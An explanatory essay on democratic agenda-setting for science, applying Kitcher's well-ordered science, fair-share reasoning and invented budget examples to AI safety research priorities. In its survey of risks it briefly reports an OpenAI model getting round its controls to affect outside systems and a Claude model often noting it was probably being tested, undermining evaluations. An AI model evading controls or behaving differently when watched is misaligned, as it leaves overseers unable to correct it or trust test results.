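# Democratic agenda-setting for science and the choice of AI safety research priorities

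## What a research agenda for AI safety decides

Democratic agenda-setting for science is the idea that the public should help choose which problems researchers work on, alongside scientists and their funders. The idea applies to any field whose results affect people who had no say in the research, including AI safety research, which aims to understand, prevent or limit harm from AI systems, from present harms to users up to catastrophe. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, that investment in making AI more capable outpaces the effort to make it safe. A safety team that takes up one problem therefore usually leaves another alone.

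A research agenda is the set of problems a field works on and the share of money and people each receives. Some agendas are written down, but more often an agenda is the sum of many separate decisions: a doctoral student picks a thesis topic, a foundation announces a call for proposals, a company moves five engineers from one team to another. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, is a written agenda based on conversations at events in 2023, most of them at a workshop in Berkeley. It contains fifteen proposals, ranging from liability law to methods for working out why a model produces the output it does. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues dropped ideas that involved no new research, ideas that few participants supported, and ideas that no contributor was available to discuss in depth. The last filter is a sensible way to finish a paper, but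 it depends on who took part and has little to do with how much a problem matters.

A research agenda for AI safety affects what people will know how to do in the future, whereas a regulation sets out what companies or people must do now. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts applications by level of risk and attaches different obligations to each level, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A rule about how a model should behave is narrower: a developer might train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a biological attack. The research agenda affects whether, in five years, anyone will know how to make that refusal hold against a determined user, or how to check that it holds. It also limits what legislators can later require, because they can only require tests that somebody has invented.

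People protected by a safety rule can see when a government repeals it and object, but a research field may lose interest in a problem without any announcement. The yearly *International AI Safety Report* is a review of evidence and not an agenda, but it made a similar choice unusually openly. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reasoned that scientific understanding is thinnest there and that a United Nations panel would deal with the broader concerns. Those reasons are fair, but a reader worried mainly about biased software now has to look elsewhere.

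### The risks that compete for researchers

Classifications of AI risk vary, and a single incident often fits several categories. Five broad categories cover most of what safety researchers might study.

Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say this would require three conditions at once: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. Some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By the summer, according to the World Internet Conference, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments and affected real outside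 systems. OpenAI's model got round its controls, whereas Anthropic had misconfigured its tests. These cases fall well short of the full scenario, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, but they make it harder to treat the risk as pure speculation.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, and the two kinds that worry safety researchers most are cyberattacks and biological attacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair vulnerabilities, and it remains uncertain whether they or attackers gain more. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. By July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues thought a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible within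 months or years.

Ordinary use of AI can harm users. Some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it. Chatbots have also affirmed the harmful beliefs of vulnerable people, in some cases before a suicide. Users can also lose skills. In one study, clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months had become 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

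Discrimination occurs when a system treats some groups worse than others. Researchers have documented it in image recognition, language models and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. This work developed largely separately from research on loss of control. Curtis and colleagues describe an "AI ethics" tradition concerned with fairness, privacy and accountability, and an "AI safety" tradition that started from the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The two have disagreed about priorities, at times in open conflict. This report uses "AI safety research" broadly to include both.

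Disruption of society is the most diffuse of the five. It includes lost jobs, widening inequality and a public debate full of fabricated material, such as the video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely showed a candidate withdrawing. Such effects are hard to measure, as the evidence on jobs shows. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment. The World Internet Conference reports Bank of Korea research which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

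### Three questions inside one choice

Suppose a foundation can pay for one more research team, and its trustees must decide whether the team will study emotional dependence on chatbots or loss of control over AI. They will have to answer three distinct questions, even if they don't notice the distinction.

One question that a research agenda for AI safety decides is how bad each harm would be, which is a question of values. Dependence on AI hurts particular people now, while loss of control over AI might hurt everyone, including people not yet born, perhaps irreversibly. No measurement can establish how many cases of dependence should count for as much as a loss of control.

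Another factual question is how likely each harm is. For dependence, a starting figure is that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, or 150,000 in every 100 million, though heightened attachment is not in itself an injury. There is no comparable count for loss of control, so the trustees would have to rely on conflicting laboratory tests, arguments and expert opinions.

Research problems also differ in tractability, meaning how likely additional research is to make progress on them. For the mental-health effects of chatbots, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, much like clinical trials, which researchers know how to run. In research on loss of control, even basic tests can be unreliable. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, concluded that its results for one of Anthropic's Claude models could not be reliable evidence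 of how the model would otherwise behave, because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. One trustee might take this as a reason to spend the money elsewhere, while another might think that one more team could matter most in a field short of good methods.

A little arithmetic shows how the three answers combine. As a rough approximation,

benefit of the research = severity × likelihood × share of the risk that the research removes.

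In an example with invented numbers, the harm from dependence counts as 1 unit. It is already happening, so its likelihood is 1, and the new team would remove a hundredth of it, for a benefit of 0.01. Loss of control has a likelihood of one in a hundred, and the team would remove a thousandth of that risk if it worked on control instead. Work on control is then the better choice only if loss of control is more than 1,000 times as bad as dependence. A trustee who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad will fund work on control, for a benefit of 0.1. A colleague who accepts every factual estimate but thinks it is only 100 times as bad will fund work on dependence, because the benefit of work on control is then only 0.001. A third trustee agrees with the first that loss of control is 10,000 times as bad but puts its likelihood at one in 10,000, so she also gets 0.001 and votes for dependence. She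 and the first trustee disagree about a fact, and better evidence on likelihood could settle their disagreement. Such evidence cannot settle the disagreement between the first trustee and the colleague, who agree on the likelihood but not on how bad loss of control would be.

The formula is crude because it assumes that all harms fit on a single scale, a value judgement that some people would reject. But it does show why a bare ranking of research priorities is hard to argue with, since readers can't tell from the ranking which of the three answers produced it.

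Published assessments often fail to separate how likely a harm is from how severe it would be. The World Internet Conference makes a useful start by listing the evidence for five groups of risk in one column and their severity in another. But its severity entry for criminal misuse includes the observation that incident numbers continue to rise rapidly, which is a fact about frequency. An OECD monitor logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, but it collects them from media reports, so part of the rise may reflect growing press attention. Such a record also omits catastrophes that have never happened, however likely they may be.

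Tractability is the easiest consideration to overlook, because people tend to assume that the worst problems deserve the most research. For example, few harms are more severe than child sexual abuse imagery, and AI-generated material of this kind has become much more common. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that the science of preventing it is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Some research is still worth doing, for instance on openly released models, but a government that cared about this harm above all others might do more good by inspecting companies than by funding research.

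A machine learning specialist knows more than most people about how likely some harms from AI are and which methods look promising. It is much less obvious that she has special authority to judge how bad one harm is compared with another, and much of the dispute over who should set the agenda is about whether she does.

### The post-war bargain and its rivals

For science in general, the best-known answer in the United States is *Science: The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report on postwar research sent to the president in July 1945. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed the government's wartime research office, asked for public money for basic research in universities and research institutes, and promised better health, new jobs and stronger defence in return. The new agency would answer to the president and Congress for its programme, but the institutions doing the research would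 decide its method and scope. Scientists would choose their own subjects, in what Bush called "the free play of free intellects". Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia had a rival plan that tied research to national priorities and gave labour, industry, agriculture, small business and education seats on an advisory board. President Truman preferred Kilgore's approach, and in 1947 he vetoed a bill that would have made the agency's director answer to its board instead of to him. In 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation as a compromise between the two camps.

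The bargain has come under strain. Career rewards in science go to work that other scientists admire, and *Toward More Inclusive Science* (2025) takes up the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz's argument that much research has therefore lost sight of the better world it was supposed to help create. The same chapter cites surveys showing that trust in researchers remains high, but that unconditional deference to science has given way to more conditional support. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?* (2026), Mills points out that permanent public funding also turned scientists into one more group competing for public money. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed the foundation's governing board, and in May the White House budget office proposed to give political appointees the final say on research grants. The foundation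 planned to bring its own grantmaking into line with that proposal but had dropped the plan, at least for now, by mid-November, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026). Mills considers partisan control by the White House worse than the problem it is meant to cure, but he thinks the demand for democratic accountability is legitimate and that Congress is better placed to meet it.

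Three main groups could set the agenda for AI safety research. Experts could set it by judging which problems are important and ready for study. Funders, whether governments, companies or philanthropists, could set it by deciding what to pay for. Or the public could set it, as in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, which pursues the problems that ideal, informed and mutually engaged deliberators would choose.

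## Kitcher's well-ordered science, step by step

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, set out the ideal of well-ordered science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). The 2001 book briefly mentions the quarrel between Bush and Kilgore, as The Nation noted. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a 2002 review in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Dale Jamieson compared scientists' faith in Bush's bargain to business executives' claim that unregulated profit-seeking will cure poverty, and thought Kitcher had shown how weak its foundations were. Kitcher's alternative begins with what scientists are looking for.

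Kitcher's premise is that scientists seek significant truths, and that a truth is significant because of its connection with something people need or are curious about. This is narrower than the usual view that science aims at truth, since there are endlessly many truths and almost all of them, such as the number of leaves on a particular oak last Tuesday, interest nobody. Eigi (2016), in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, explains the idea through Kitcher's comparison with maps. A map's accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it, but whether a good map shows footpaths, rock types or bus routes depends on who will use it. Kitcher thinks human interests similarly determine which questions are worth asking, but not their answers, which depend on how the world is.

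Kitcher considered several versions of the view that scientific questions have a natural ranking, with the most general laws at the top, and rejected them all. Many important findings in biology do not follow from the laws of chemistry or physics, and biologists' concepts often cannot be translated into physical terms. That leaves many local bodies of law and explanation, and he sees no way to say why researchers single out some of them without mentioning what people care about. Those interests include pure curiosity, which is hard to separate from practical interests because a project begun out of curiosity may later prove useful, and an obscure problem often grows out of a practical one.

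A question may also have an answer that nobody should look for. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, gives the example of how to build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon from ingredients anyone can acquire. Even if researchers set aside the dangerous questions and the pointless ones, they will have far more left than they can pursue.

Choosing among these means weighing one group's interests against another's. According to *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren, 2013), Kitcher turned to democracy partly because this is hard. He doubted that anyone could defend an objective measure of well-being, and he had no method for adding up the well-being of different people. So he asked which research members of a democratic society would choose if they deliberated under very good conditions.

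### Four ways to set the agenda

Kitcher distinguishes four ways of setting the research agenda. Under internal elitism, scientists alone set it. Under external elitism, scientists set it together with their funders. Under vulgar democracy, the majority's preferences set the priorities, however uninformed they are. Under enlightened democracy, which Kitcher favours, representatives of every part of society decide after scientists have tutored them.

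Kitcher's case against internal elitism is partly historical. The Royal Society of London began in the 1660s as a club for "gentlemen free and unconfin'd". It excluded tradesmen, whose worldly interests might corrupt research, and admitted no women until 1945. Its early members could reasonably choose their own questions, because they were mostly satisfying their own curiosity. Scientists today influence medicine, farming and public policy, yet many still think they alone should judge which questions matter. Kitcher believes they will easily overlook the needs of people unlike themselves.

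David Goodstein, a physicist who reviewed the 2001 book for American Scientist (2002), remained "an unreconstructed internal elitist" after reading this argument. He recalled long discussions with Richard Feynman, who thought that a problem was important if its solution threw unexpected light on other problems. Goodstein thought that some scientists have a gift for finding such problems and that democracy has nothing to do with it. This is a good argument for letting physicists choose among problems in physics, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a government should spend more on malaria or on diabetes, since a researcher can have excellent taste in problems and no special knowledge of whose suffering should come first.

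Goodstein describes external elitism as the status quo and says he reluctantly yields to it when he needs more funding. Kitcher objects that scientists and funders together are still a small, unrepresentative part of the population. Drug research illustrates the problem. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, used an estimate that a new drug cost about $800 million to develop. Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, killed about 51,000 people a year. To recover the $800 million from one year's fatal cases, a company would have had to charge each of those patients more than $15,000, but 88% of sufferers lived on less than $2 a day. A drug company can therefore ignore these patients for financial reasons, without any ill will toward them.

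Vulgar democracy would at least count everyone's wishes, but Kitcher fears a "tyranny of the ignorant", in which valuable research loses out because most voters have never heard of it. Vulgar democracy also tempts scientists to mislead voters. If voters want cures, researchers whose work has little to do with cures will promise them anyway, and worthwhile projects will win support on false grounds. Kitcher calls this false consciousness. Goodstein rejects Kitcher's conclusions but admits that many scientists have adopted "the embarrassing habit" of claiming that their work will bring material benefits.

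Actual arrangements don't fit any of these labels neatly. Eigi reports that Kitcher thinks the course of research in today's democracies emerges from unplanned interactions between the interests of scientists and funders and the majority's untutored wishes. Goodstein and Jamieson complain that he likes to set up two extremes and place his own view between them. Jamieson adds that this lets him avoid the most plausible versions of the views he rejects. For instance, internal elitism looks more reasonable if scientists consult patients before deciding, although it then starts to resemble Kitcher's own proposal.

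### The deliberation of 2001

Well-ordered science is a more elaborate version of enlightened democracy. Kitcher defines it by imagining deliberators who represent the different points of view in a society and must settle the research agenda together.

The deliberators arrive with their own preferences. One may want a cure for her son's illness, another may want cheaper energy, and a third may want to know how the universe began. Scientists then tutor them, explaining which lines of research are available and what each could contribute to practical life or to knowledge, and the deliberators revise their preferences in response. The woman with the sick son may learn that the most promising route to a cure runs through basic research on cells, and decide that she wants this research too.

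Kitcher thinks good tutoring would include some history of science. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan chose to study fruit flies rather than tackle human heredity directly, and his work eventually led to the molecular biology that much medical research now depends on. Deliberators who know this will be slower to dismiss basic research as a luxury. They might also support a brilliant scientist's risky proposal because of her past record, or fund research on a purely theoretical question because so many people would like to know the answer. Kitcher concedes that the next generation will often have to revise their choices, since nobody can foresee where research will lead, but he points out that the same is true when a family plans its future.

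Next, the deliberators hear one another's preferences. They also learn the preferences of people who live outside democratic societies and have no representative in the group. They listen with sympathy, revise their preferences a second time and try to agree on a list of the outcomes they want from research, with a weight for each. If they can't agree, they vote.

Experts, whom Kitcher assumes to be objective and disinterested, then estimate the probability that a particular line of research will achieve a particular outcome on the list. A disinterested arbitrator combines these probabilities with the deliberators' weights and draws up possible agendas, showing how much money each line of research would receive under a given budget. Finally, the deliberators vote on the budget and on which agenda best reflects the community's wishes. They also decide which methods of research are morally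 unacceptable, and once results come in they use a similar process to decide how to apply them.

This division of labour roughly matches the three questions a foundation's trustees face when choosing between AI risks. The deliberators judge how much each outcome matters, and the experts judge how tractable each problem is. The third question, how likely each harm is, fits the division less neatly. Lay people can hardly decide how much weight to give to preventing a loss of control over AI without some idea of how likely it is, and they will have to get that idea from their tutors. So experts influence the agenda both before and after the deliberators set their weights.

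For science to be well-ordered, Kitcher requires actual institutions, whatever their form, to arrive at the research that the ideal deliberators would have chosen. Nobody has to hold the ideal deliberation itself. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) quotes Kitcher's warning that a real discussion across a whole population would quite probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because deliberation among real people is imperfect and very costly. The challenge, in Kitcher's words, is to find institutions that "generate roughly the right results".

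Kitcher's ideal is a standard for judging research agendas, and he leaves open who should draw them up. A funding agency that never consulted the public could meet the standard if it happened to fund the right things. In principle, so could a central planner who gave orders to every scientist, as the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel has remarked. A citizens' assembly could go through every step and still fail because its members had poor tutors or ignored one another's needs. The distinction between the standard and the procedure is clear enough, but critics have asked how anyone could know whether an institution has matched a decision that nobody ever made.

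### What changed in 2011

In the 2011 book, science is well-ordered when scientists pursue problems that participants in an ideal conversation, representing all human points of view, would endorse. *Well-Ordered Philosophy* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide, 2013) divides this conversation into three stages. In the first, tutors explain the state of research and the options for the future, and the participants say what they would like scientists to pursue. In the second, the participants compare their preferences and adjust them to one another. In the third, they consider what each option would mean for their own society, people elsewhere and future generations, with help from experts who forecast which projects are likely to succeed.

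The deliberators in Kitcher's 2011 version represent all of humanity, including people not yet born, whereas in 2001 they belonged to a democratic society and heard about the preferences of outsiders. Kitcher doubts that anyone could convincingly defend neglecting people in countries too poor to pay for research if those people were represented. Including future people could make a large difference to AI safety priorities, because they have a great deal to lose from an irreversible catastrophe and cannot vote on research that might prevent it.

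Kitcher also requires the participants to deliberate with what he calls mutual engagement. They take each other's preferences as seriously as their own and look for a plan that gives everyone an equal chance of a worthwhile life. This is demanding, because a person who cares only about harms to her own children would have to want research that protects other people's children just as much.

The two books also give different accounts of significance. In the 2001 book, scientists could determine which truths were significant, based on practical use and natural curiosity, before the deliberators brought in moral and political values. Matthew Brown, in his review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, points out that Kitcher reversed this order in 2011, so that a problem is significant because the ideal conversation would select it. On the later account, an AI researcher can't give the deliberators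 a finished list of significant problems to rank, because the deliberators have to decide what belongs on the list.

Kitcher also applied the ideal beyond the choice of problems, to the acceptance of findings as public knowledge, people's access to those findings and dissent about them. He argues, for example, that researchers need especially strong evidence for a claim when a mistake would do great harm to society, and what counts as too much harm is again a question of values.

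The 2011 book is also more realistic about experts. Participants find the right experts through what Kitcher calls chains of deference. They defer to scientists in general, who defer to a field, whose members defer to a subfield and ultimately to individuals. When experts' forecasts conflict, participants receive all of them, along with the reasons for each and the forecasters' track records. This suits AI safety better than Kitcher's 2001 account, which relied on disinterested experts, because specialists disagree sharply about loss of control. But it gives lay people a harder task, because they must judge between the experts whose advice they need, and track records are of limited help in judging forecasts of an event that has never happened.

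Kitcher still considered the full conversation impossible, but he thought a useful ideal should suggest some first steps towards it. In 2013 he proposed a survey of what science has achieved and where its prospects are best, and an equally broad survey of human needs that includes countries too poor to invest heavily in research. A representative group who knew both surveys thoroughly would then try to balance the available resources. The Singapore Consensus is something like the survey of prospects for AI safety, but it does not cover human needs.

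The 2011 book also proposes citizen juries. According to Henry Richardson's review, *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, scientists would take a small group of citizens "behind the scenes", tutor them, and send them back to inform their communities and report the reaction. Richardson reads these juries as mainly communicating and only occasionally arbitrating. Kitcher is thus more cautious about giving actual citizens power over research than the word "democracy" might suggest.

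### Fair shares for disease research

Kitcher's best-known claim about what ideal deliberators would choose concerns research on disease. James Flory and Kitcher proposed the fair-share principle in 2004, and Reiss and Kitcher treat it as a necessary condition for well-ordered science. Where diseases are about equally tractable, each should receive a share of the world's research money that matches its share of the suffering caused by all disease:

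share of research money = suffering from the disease ÷ suffering from all diseases.

If a respiratory infection causes twice as much suffering as a particular cancer, and researchers have equally promising approaches to both, research on the infection should receive about twice as much money.

Suffering is hard to measure, so these philosophers use disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which add the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with disability. In the 2001 figures that Reiss and Kitcher cite, malaria accounted for 46.5 million of the world's 1,470 million DALYs, or about 3.2%. The same share of the $105.9 billion spent on health research would have been about $3.3 billion, but malaria research received $288 million. Diabetes caused about a third as many DALYs, but research on it received $1,653 million, or $102 per DALY compared with $6 for malaria.

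Wang (2025) recounts in *On the unfairness of the "fair-share principle" for health research* that Flory and Kitcher reached much the same conclusion whether they counted deaths or DALYs, because malaria and tuberculosis kill so many young people. They thought individual researchers had a responsibility to help close the gap, for instance by moving from arthritis to infectious diseases. They also suggested that rich countries, above all the United States, could increase their research budgets, so that funding for neglected diseases could catch up while cancer research kept roughly the same funding.

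The tractability condition is brief but important. In 2011 Kitcher stated the principle "waiving considerations of tractability", and Larroulet Philippi observes that he does not say how to balance tractability against suffering when the two conflict. Suppose one disease causes twice as much suffering as another, but research on it is half as likely to succeed. If the deliberators multiply suffering by the chance of success, the two diseases will receive equal funding. If they believe everyone has an equal claim to health, however hard their illness is to treat, they might give the less tractable disease much more. The description of the ideal deliberators does not determine which allocation they would prefer.

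Wang raises further difficulties. In 2019, back and neck pain together accounted for 3.37% of global DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together for 3.8%. If the problems were about equally tractable, the fair-share principle would mean spending almost equally on each pair, although an average case of malaria is far worse than an average case of back pain. The philosopher Joseph Millum has proposed giving extra weight to severe conditions for this reason, but he does not say how much. Cost also matters, because a line of research may be tractable and still very expensive, as some cancer research with radioactive drugs is.

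These objections are serious if the principle is a formula for setting budgets, but they do much less to defend the budgets that Reiss and Kitcher criticised. Keren, who rejects Kitcher's ideal for science, still thinks that any plausible form of egalitarianism would rule out the neglect of certain diseases of the poor. Giving extra weight to severe illness would also strengthen the case for malaria research.

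A fair-share principle for AI risks would face a problem earlier, when deliberators tried to measure suffering. There are no statistics on loss of control comparable to those on malaria, so the deliberators would have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each risk.

### An invented example with three lines of research

Suppose the deliberators have to divide a budget among research on loss of control, misuse and harms to users. All the numbers here are invented. Before any tutoring, they give the three lines of research weights of 20, 30 and 50 out of 100, perhaps because several of them know a teenager who spends hours talking to a chatbot. Then their tutors describe how models have behaved in tests, and a deliberator who runs a hospital explains what a cyberattack would do to her patients. The group revises its weights to 40, 35 and 25. Experts estimate that research has a 0.10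 chance of success on loss of control, 0.20 on misuse and 0.30 on harms to users.

One agenda the arbitrator might offer divides the money in proportion to weight times chance:

share of the budget = (weight × chance) ÷ the sum of weight × chance for all three lines.

With the tutored weights, the products are 4, 7 and 7.5, which add up to 18.5. Loss of control therefore receives 4 ÷ 18.5 of the budget, or about 22%. The table shows how the result changes with the weights and the chances. One row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

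| | Loss of control | Misuse | Harms to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untutored weights | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Tutored weights | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Experts' chances of success | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Budget with untutored weights | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| Budget with tutored weights | 22% | 38% | 41% |
| Tutored weights, with the chance for loss of control doubled to 0.20 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Tutored weights, ignoring tractability | 40% | 35% | 25% |

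Kitcher does not prescribe proportional splitting, which makes the best use of the money only if each doubling of a line's budget adds the same benefit, and that benefit is proportional to the line's weight times its chance of success. If every extra dollar did as much good as the one before, the arbitrator would maximise the expected benefit by giving the entire budget to harms to users, because 7.5 is slightly more than 7. Kitcher expects the chance of success to rise as more researchers join a project, at least up to a point. His deliberators have to balance supporting many lines of research against the danger of spreading the money so thinly that none succeeds, and they may prefer a risky project with an enormous potential benefit to a safer one. An arbitrator could use these considerations to draw up several agendas for them to vote on.

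In the example, tutoring raises the share for loss of control from 9% to 22%. Research on harms to users still receives the most money, even though the deliberators now give those harms the lowest weight, because the experts think it is three times as likely to succeed as research on loss of control.

Now suppose the experts revise one number, raising the chance for loss of control from 0.10 to 0.20. The deliberators' priorities stay the same, but loss of control goes from the smallest share of the budget to the largest. It gains 14 percentage points, compared with 13 from tutoring and listening. Tutoring moved more of the total budget, about 25% against 14%, but by changing all three weights. Because the formula multiplies weights by chances, doubling the chance for a line has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to the others.

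A fair-share rule that ignored the experts' estimates of tractability would give the three lines 40%, 35% and 25%. The deliberators would then be spending money as if research on loss of control were as likely to succeed as research on harms to users, which is false in this example. The experts would still have influenced the weights through the tutoring.

Two competent and honest experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 0.10 or 0.20. Forecasters of medical trials can draw on many earlier trials, but nobody has a comparable record for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Under the 2001 procedure, the arbitrator would receive a single estimate, and the deliberators might never learn how much depended on it. Under the 2011 version, they would see both estimates and could ask for an agenda based on each, one with 22% for loss of control and the other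 with 36%. Experts' estimates can change a research agenda about as much as the public's values can, so a public that wants a say in the agenda needs to see where those estimates come from and how much they differ.

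## Objections to judging science by an imagined deliberation

Kitcher wants to compare actual research agendas with the agenda that ideal deliberators would have chosen. Nobody has held that deliberation or ever will, and most of his critics start from this fact.

### An ideal answer that nobody knows

Larroulet Philippi distinguishes ideal answers from ideal procedures. The political philosopher John Rawls derived his principles of justice from an imagined choice. They are an ideal answer because a society that has them can apply them without returning to that choice. Democracy, understood as free and regular elections with one vote for each adult, is an ideal procedure. A country cannot work out the result of an election by reflection, so it has to hold one that follows the ideal as closely as it can and accept the result.

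Well-ordered science, like Rawls's principles, is defined by what imagined deliberators would choose, and Kitcher wants institutions to arrive at those choices by whatever route works. Someone therefore has to work out what the deliberators would choose. Rawls faced the same difficulty and gave his deliberators a very simple task. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society, they all want the same basic goods, and they pick from a short list of principles. Philosophers still dispute whether he worked out their choice correctly. Kitcher's deliberators bring every human perspective and have to write an entire research agenda, including how much support each project gets. Kitcher concedes that their decisions are often "hard to predict".

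Kitcher does claim to know one of the imagined deliberators' decisions, the fair-share principle for research on disease. Larroulet Philippi replies that the principle looks plausible because diseases can be compared by the suffering they cause, and that no such single measure exists for comparing health with education or cosmology. Even within medicine, the deliberators might favour research on the diseases of the worst-off people over those that cause the most suffering in total, and nothing in Kitcher's description rules this out. Choosing between AI risks is often more like comparing health with education than like comparing malaria with diabetes. A foundation would have no way to find out the ideal split between research on loss of control and research on discrimination.

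Larroulet Philippi doesn't think mini-publics could predict what ideal deliberators would choose. A mini-public is a group of lay people, chosen to resemble a population, who are briefed, deliberate and give a judgement. Real participants can't represent every present and future interest in the world, gain a wide understanding of all the lines of research, or dedicate themselves to promoting whatever the other participants want. A forum can imitate these conditions slightly, but he thinks that is too little for a confident prediction.

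Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, is more hopeful and sees no reason in principle why people could not learn what an informed public would decide. He points to deliberative polls, a method associated with the political theorist James Fishkin, in which a random sample of citizens deliberates and then votes. Organisers have used them to choose party candidates in Greece and to guide energy policy in Texas. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a deliberative poll estimates what one population would think about one question if it knew more, while Kitcher's ideal concerns what all of humanity would choose, across the whole of science, if everyone took everyone else's wishes as seriously as their own. Polling a few hundred Texans may provide decent evidence about Texas but almost none about what humanity would choose under those conditions. Similarly,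 a government could use a well-run assembly on AI risks to learn what its own citizens prefer once they are informed, but the organisers could not truthfully present the result as well-ordered science.

Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, answered that readers often confuse an aim with the means of reaching it. Well-ordered science is the aim, and finding the means would take a large body of empirical knowledge that he said he lacked. He invited social scientists to help supply it. In 2011 he added that efforts to improve science would be "leaps in the dark" without some understanding of the destination.

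This is a good answer to the complaint that a worldwide conversation is impractical, but a poor one to Larroulet Philippi, who objects to the aim itself. If nobody knows which agenda the deliberators would choose, social scientists cannot test whether an institution is getting closer to it. He also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. They can know, for example, that less discrimination against women makes a society more just. Similarly, few people would deny that more reliable tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models would be an improvement. But Sen's approach is less useful to a trustee who could move a team from studying chatbot dependence to studying loss of control, because people disagree about whether that would be an improvement.

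### The authority of an imagined decision

Even if somebody discovered what the ideal deliberators would choose, Keren doubts that anyone would have to act on it. He thinks the idea owes some of its appeal to a comparison with medicine, where doctors treating a patient who cannot decide should try to choose what she would have chosen. If they are certain that a Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give her one, even if a transfusion would be best for her. A public that knows too little science to make an informed decision can seem to be in a similar position.

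Keren finds two flaws in the comparison. First, when doctors honour the Witness's refusal out of respect for her right to run her own life, they sacrifice only her interests. A government that follows the hypothetical wishes of a majority may sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values, which that right does not justify. Second, a patient's choice normally follows from her values, but a majority can vote against something that follows from principles the majority accepts. Keren shows this with three voters whose views are each consistent. The next example applies his pattern to AI research.

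| | Loss of control is a serious risk | If it is serious, research on it should come first | Research on it should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three people think the risk is serious, and two think that research on it should come first if it is serious. Only Ana thinks both, so an agenda that puts this research first loses by two votes to one. Anyone who wants to follow the public's values must decide whether to respect the vote on the reasons or the vote on the agenda. Kitcher's deliberators would first try to agree, and Ana might win over one of the others. If she failed, they would vote and face the same problem.

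A defender of Kitcher could say that this objection would also count against elected parliaments, since they too sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values. Keren replies that actual decisions can bind people in a way that imagined ones cannot. A woman who signs a contract gives herself a reason to pay that she would not have if she had merely been willing to sign. He quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said of Rawls's argument that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Some benefits of democracy also depend on people taking part. John Stuart Mill thought that sharing in public decisions improved citizens' characters, which an imagined vote cannot do. Keren also objects that if policy only had to match what an informed public would want, it would hardly matter how misinformed the actual public was. The philosopher Heather Douglas voiced a similar doubt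 about hypothetical consent in 2013, according to Larroulet Philippi.

Keren argued in his earlier paper that someone can be firmly committed to democracy without having to accept a democratic research agenda. One reason is that people have a right to spend their own money on research that interests them. Another is that a principle that counts everyone's well-being equally may give a larger say to the people a decision affects most. His example is research pursued purely for knowledge, which matters most to the scientists who devote their lives to it. AI safety specialists can't claim a larger say on the basis that they have more at stake, because a loss of control could affect everyone.

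Kitcher's 2011 defence of the ideal relies on a general theory of ethics in which sound moral principles are those that equals would endorse in an ideal conversation. Keren points out that the participants might endorse a principle that leaves the research agenda to somebody else.

If Keren is right, a philanthropist who learns that informed citizens would prefer different AI research has a reason to re-examine her judgement, but she is not obliged to change what she funds. A public agency would be obliged to change its priorities if its parliament actually voted for that.

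### Kitcher's wishes and the deliberators' choices

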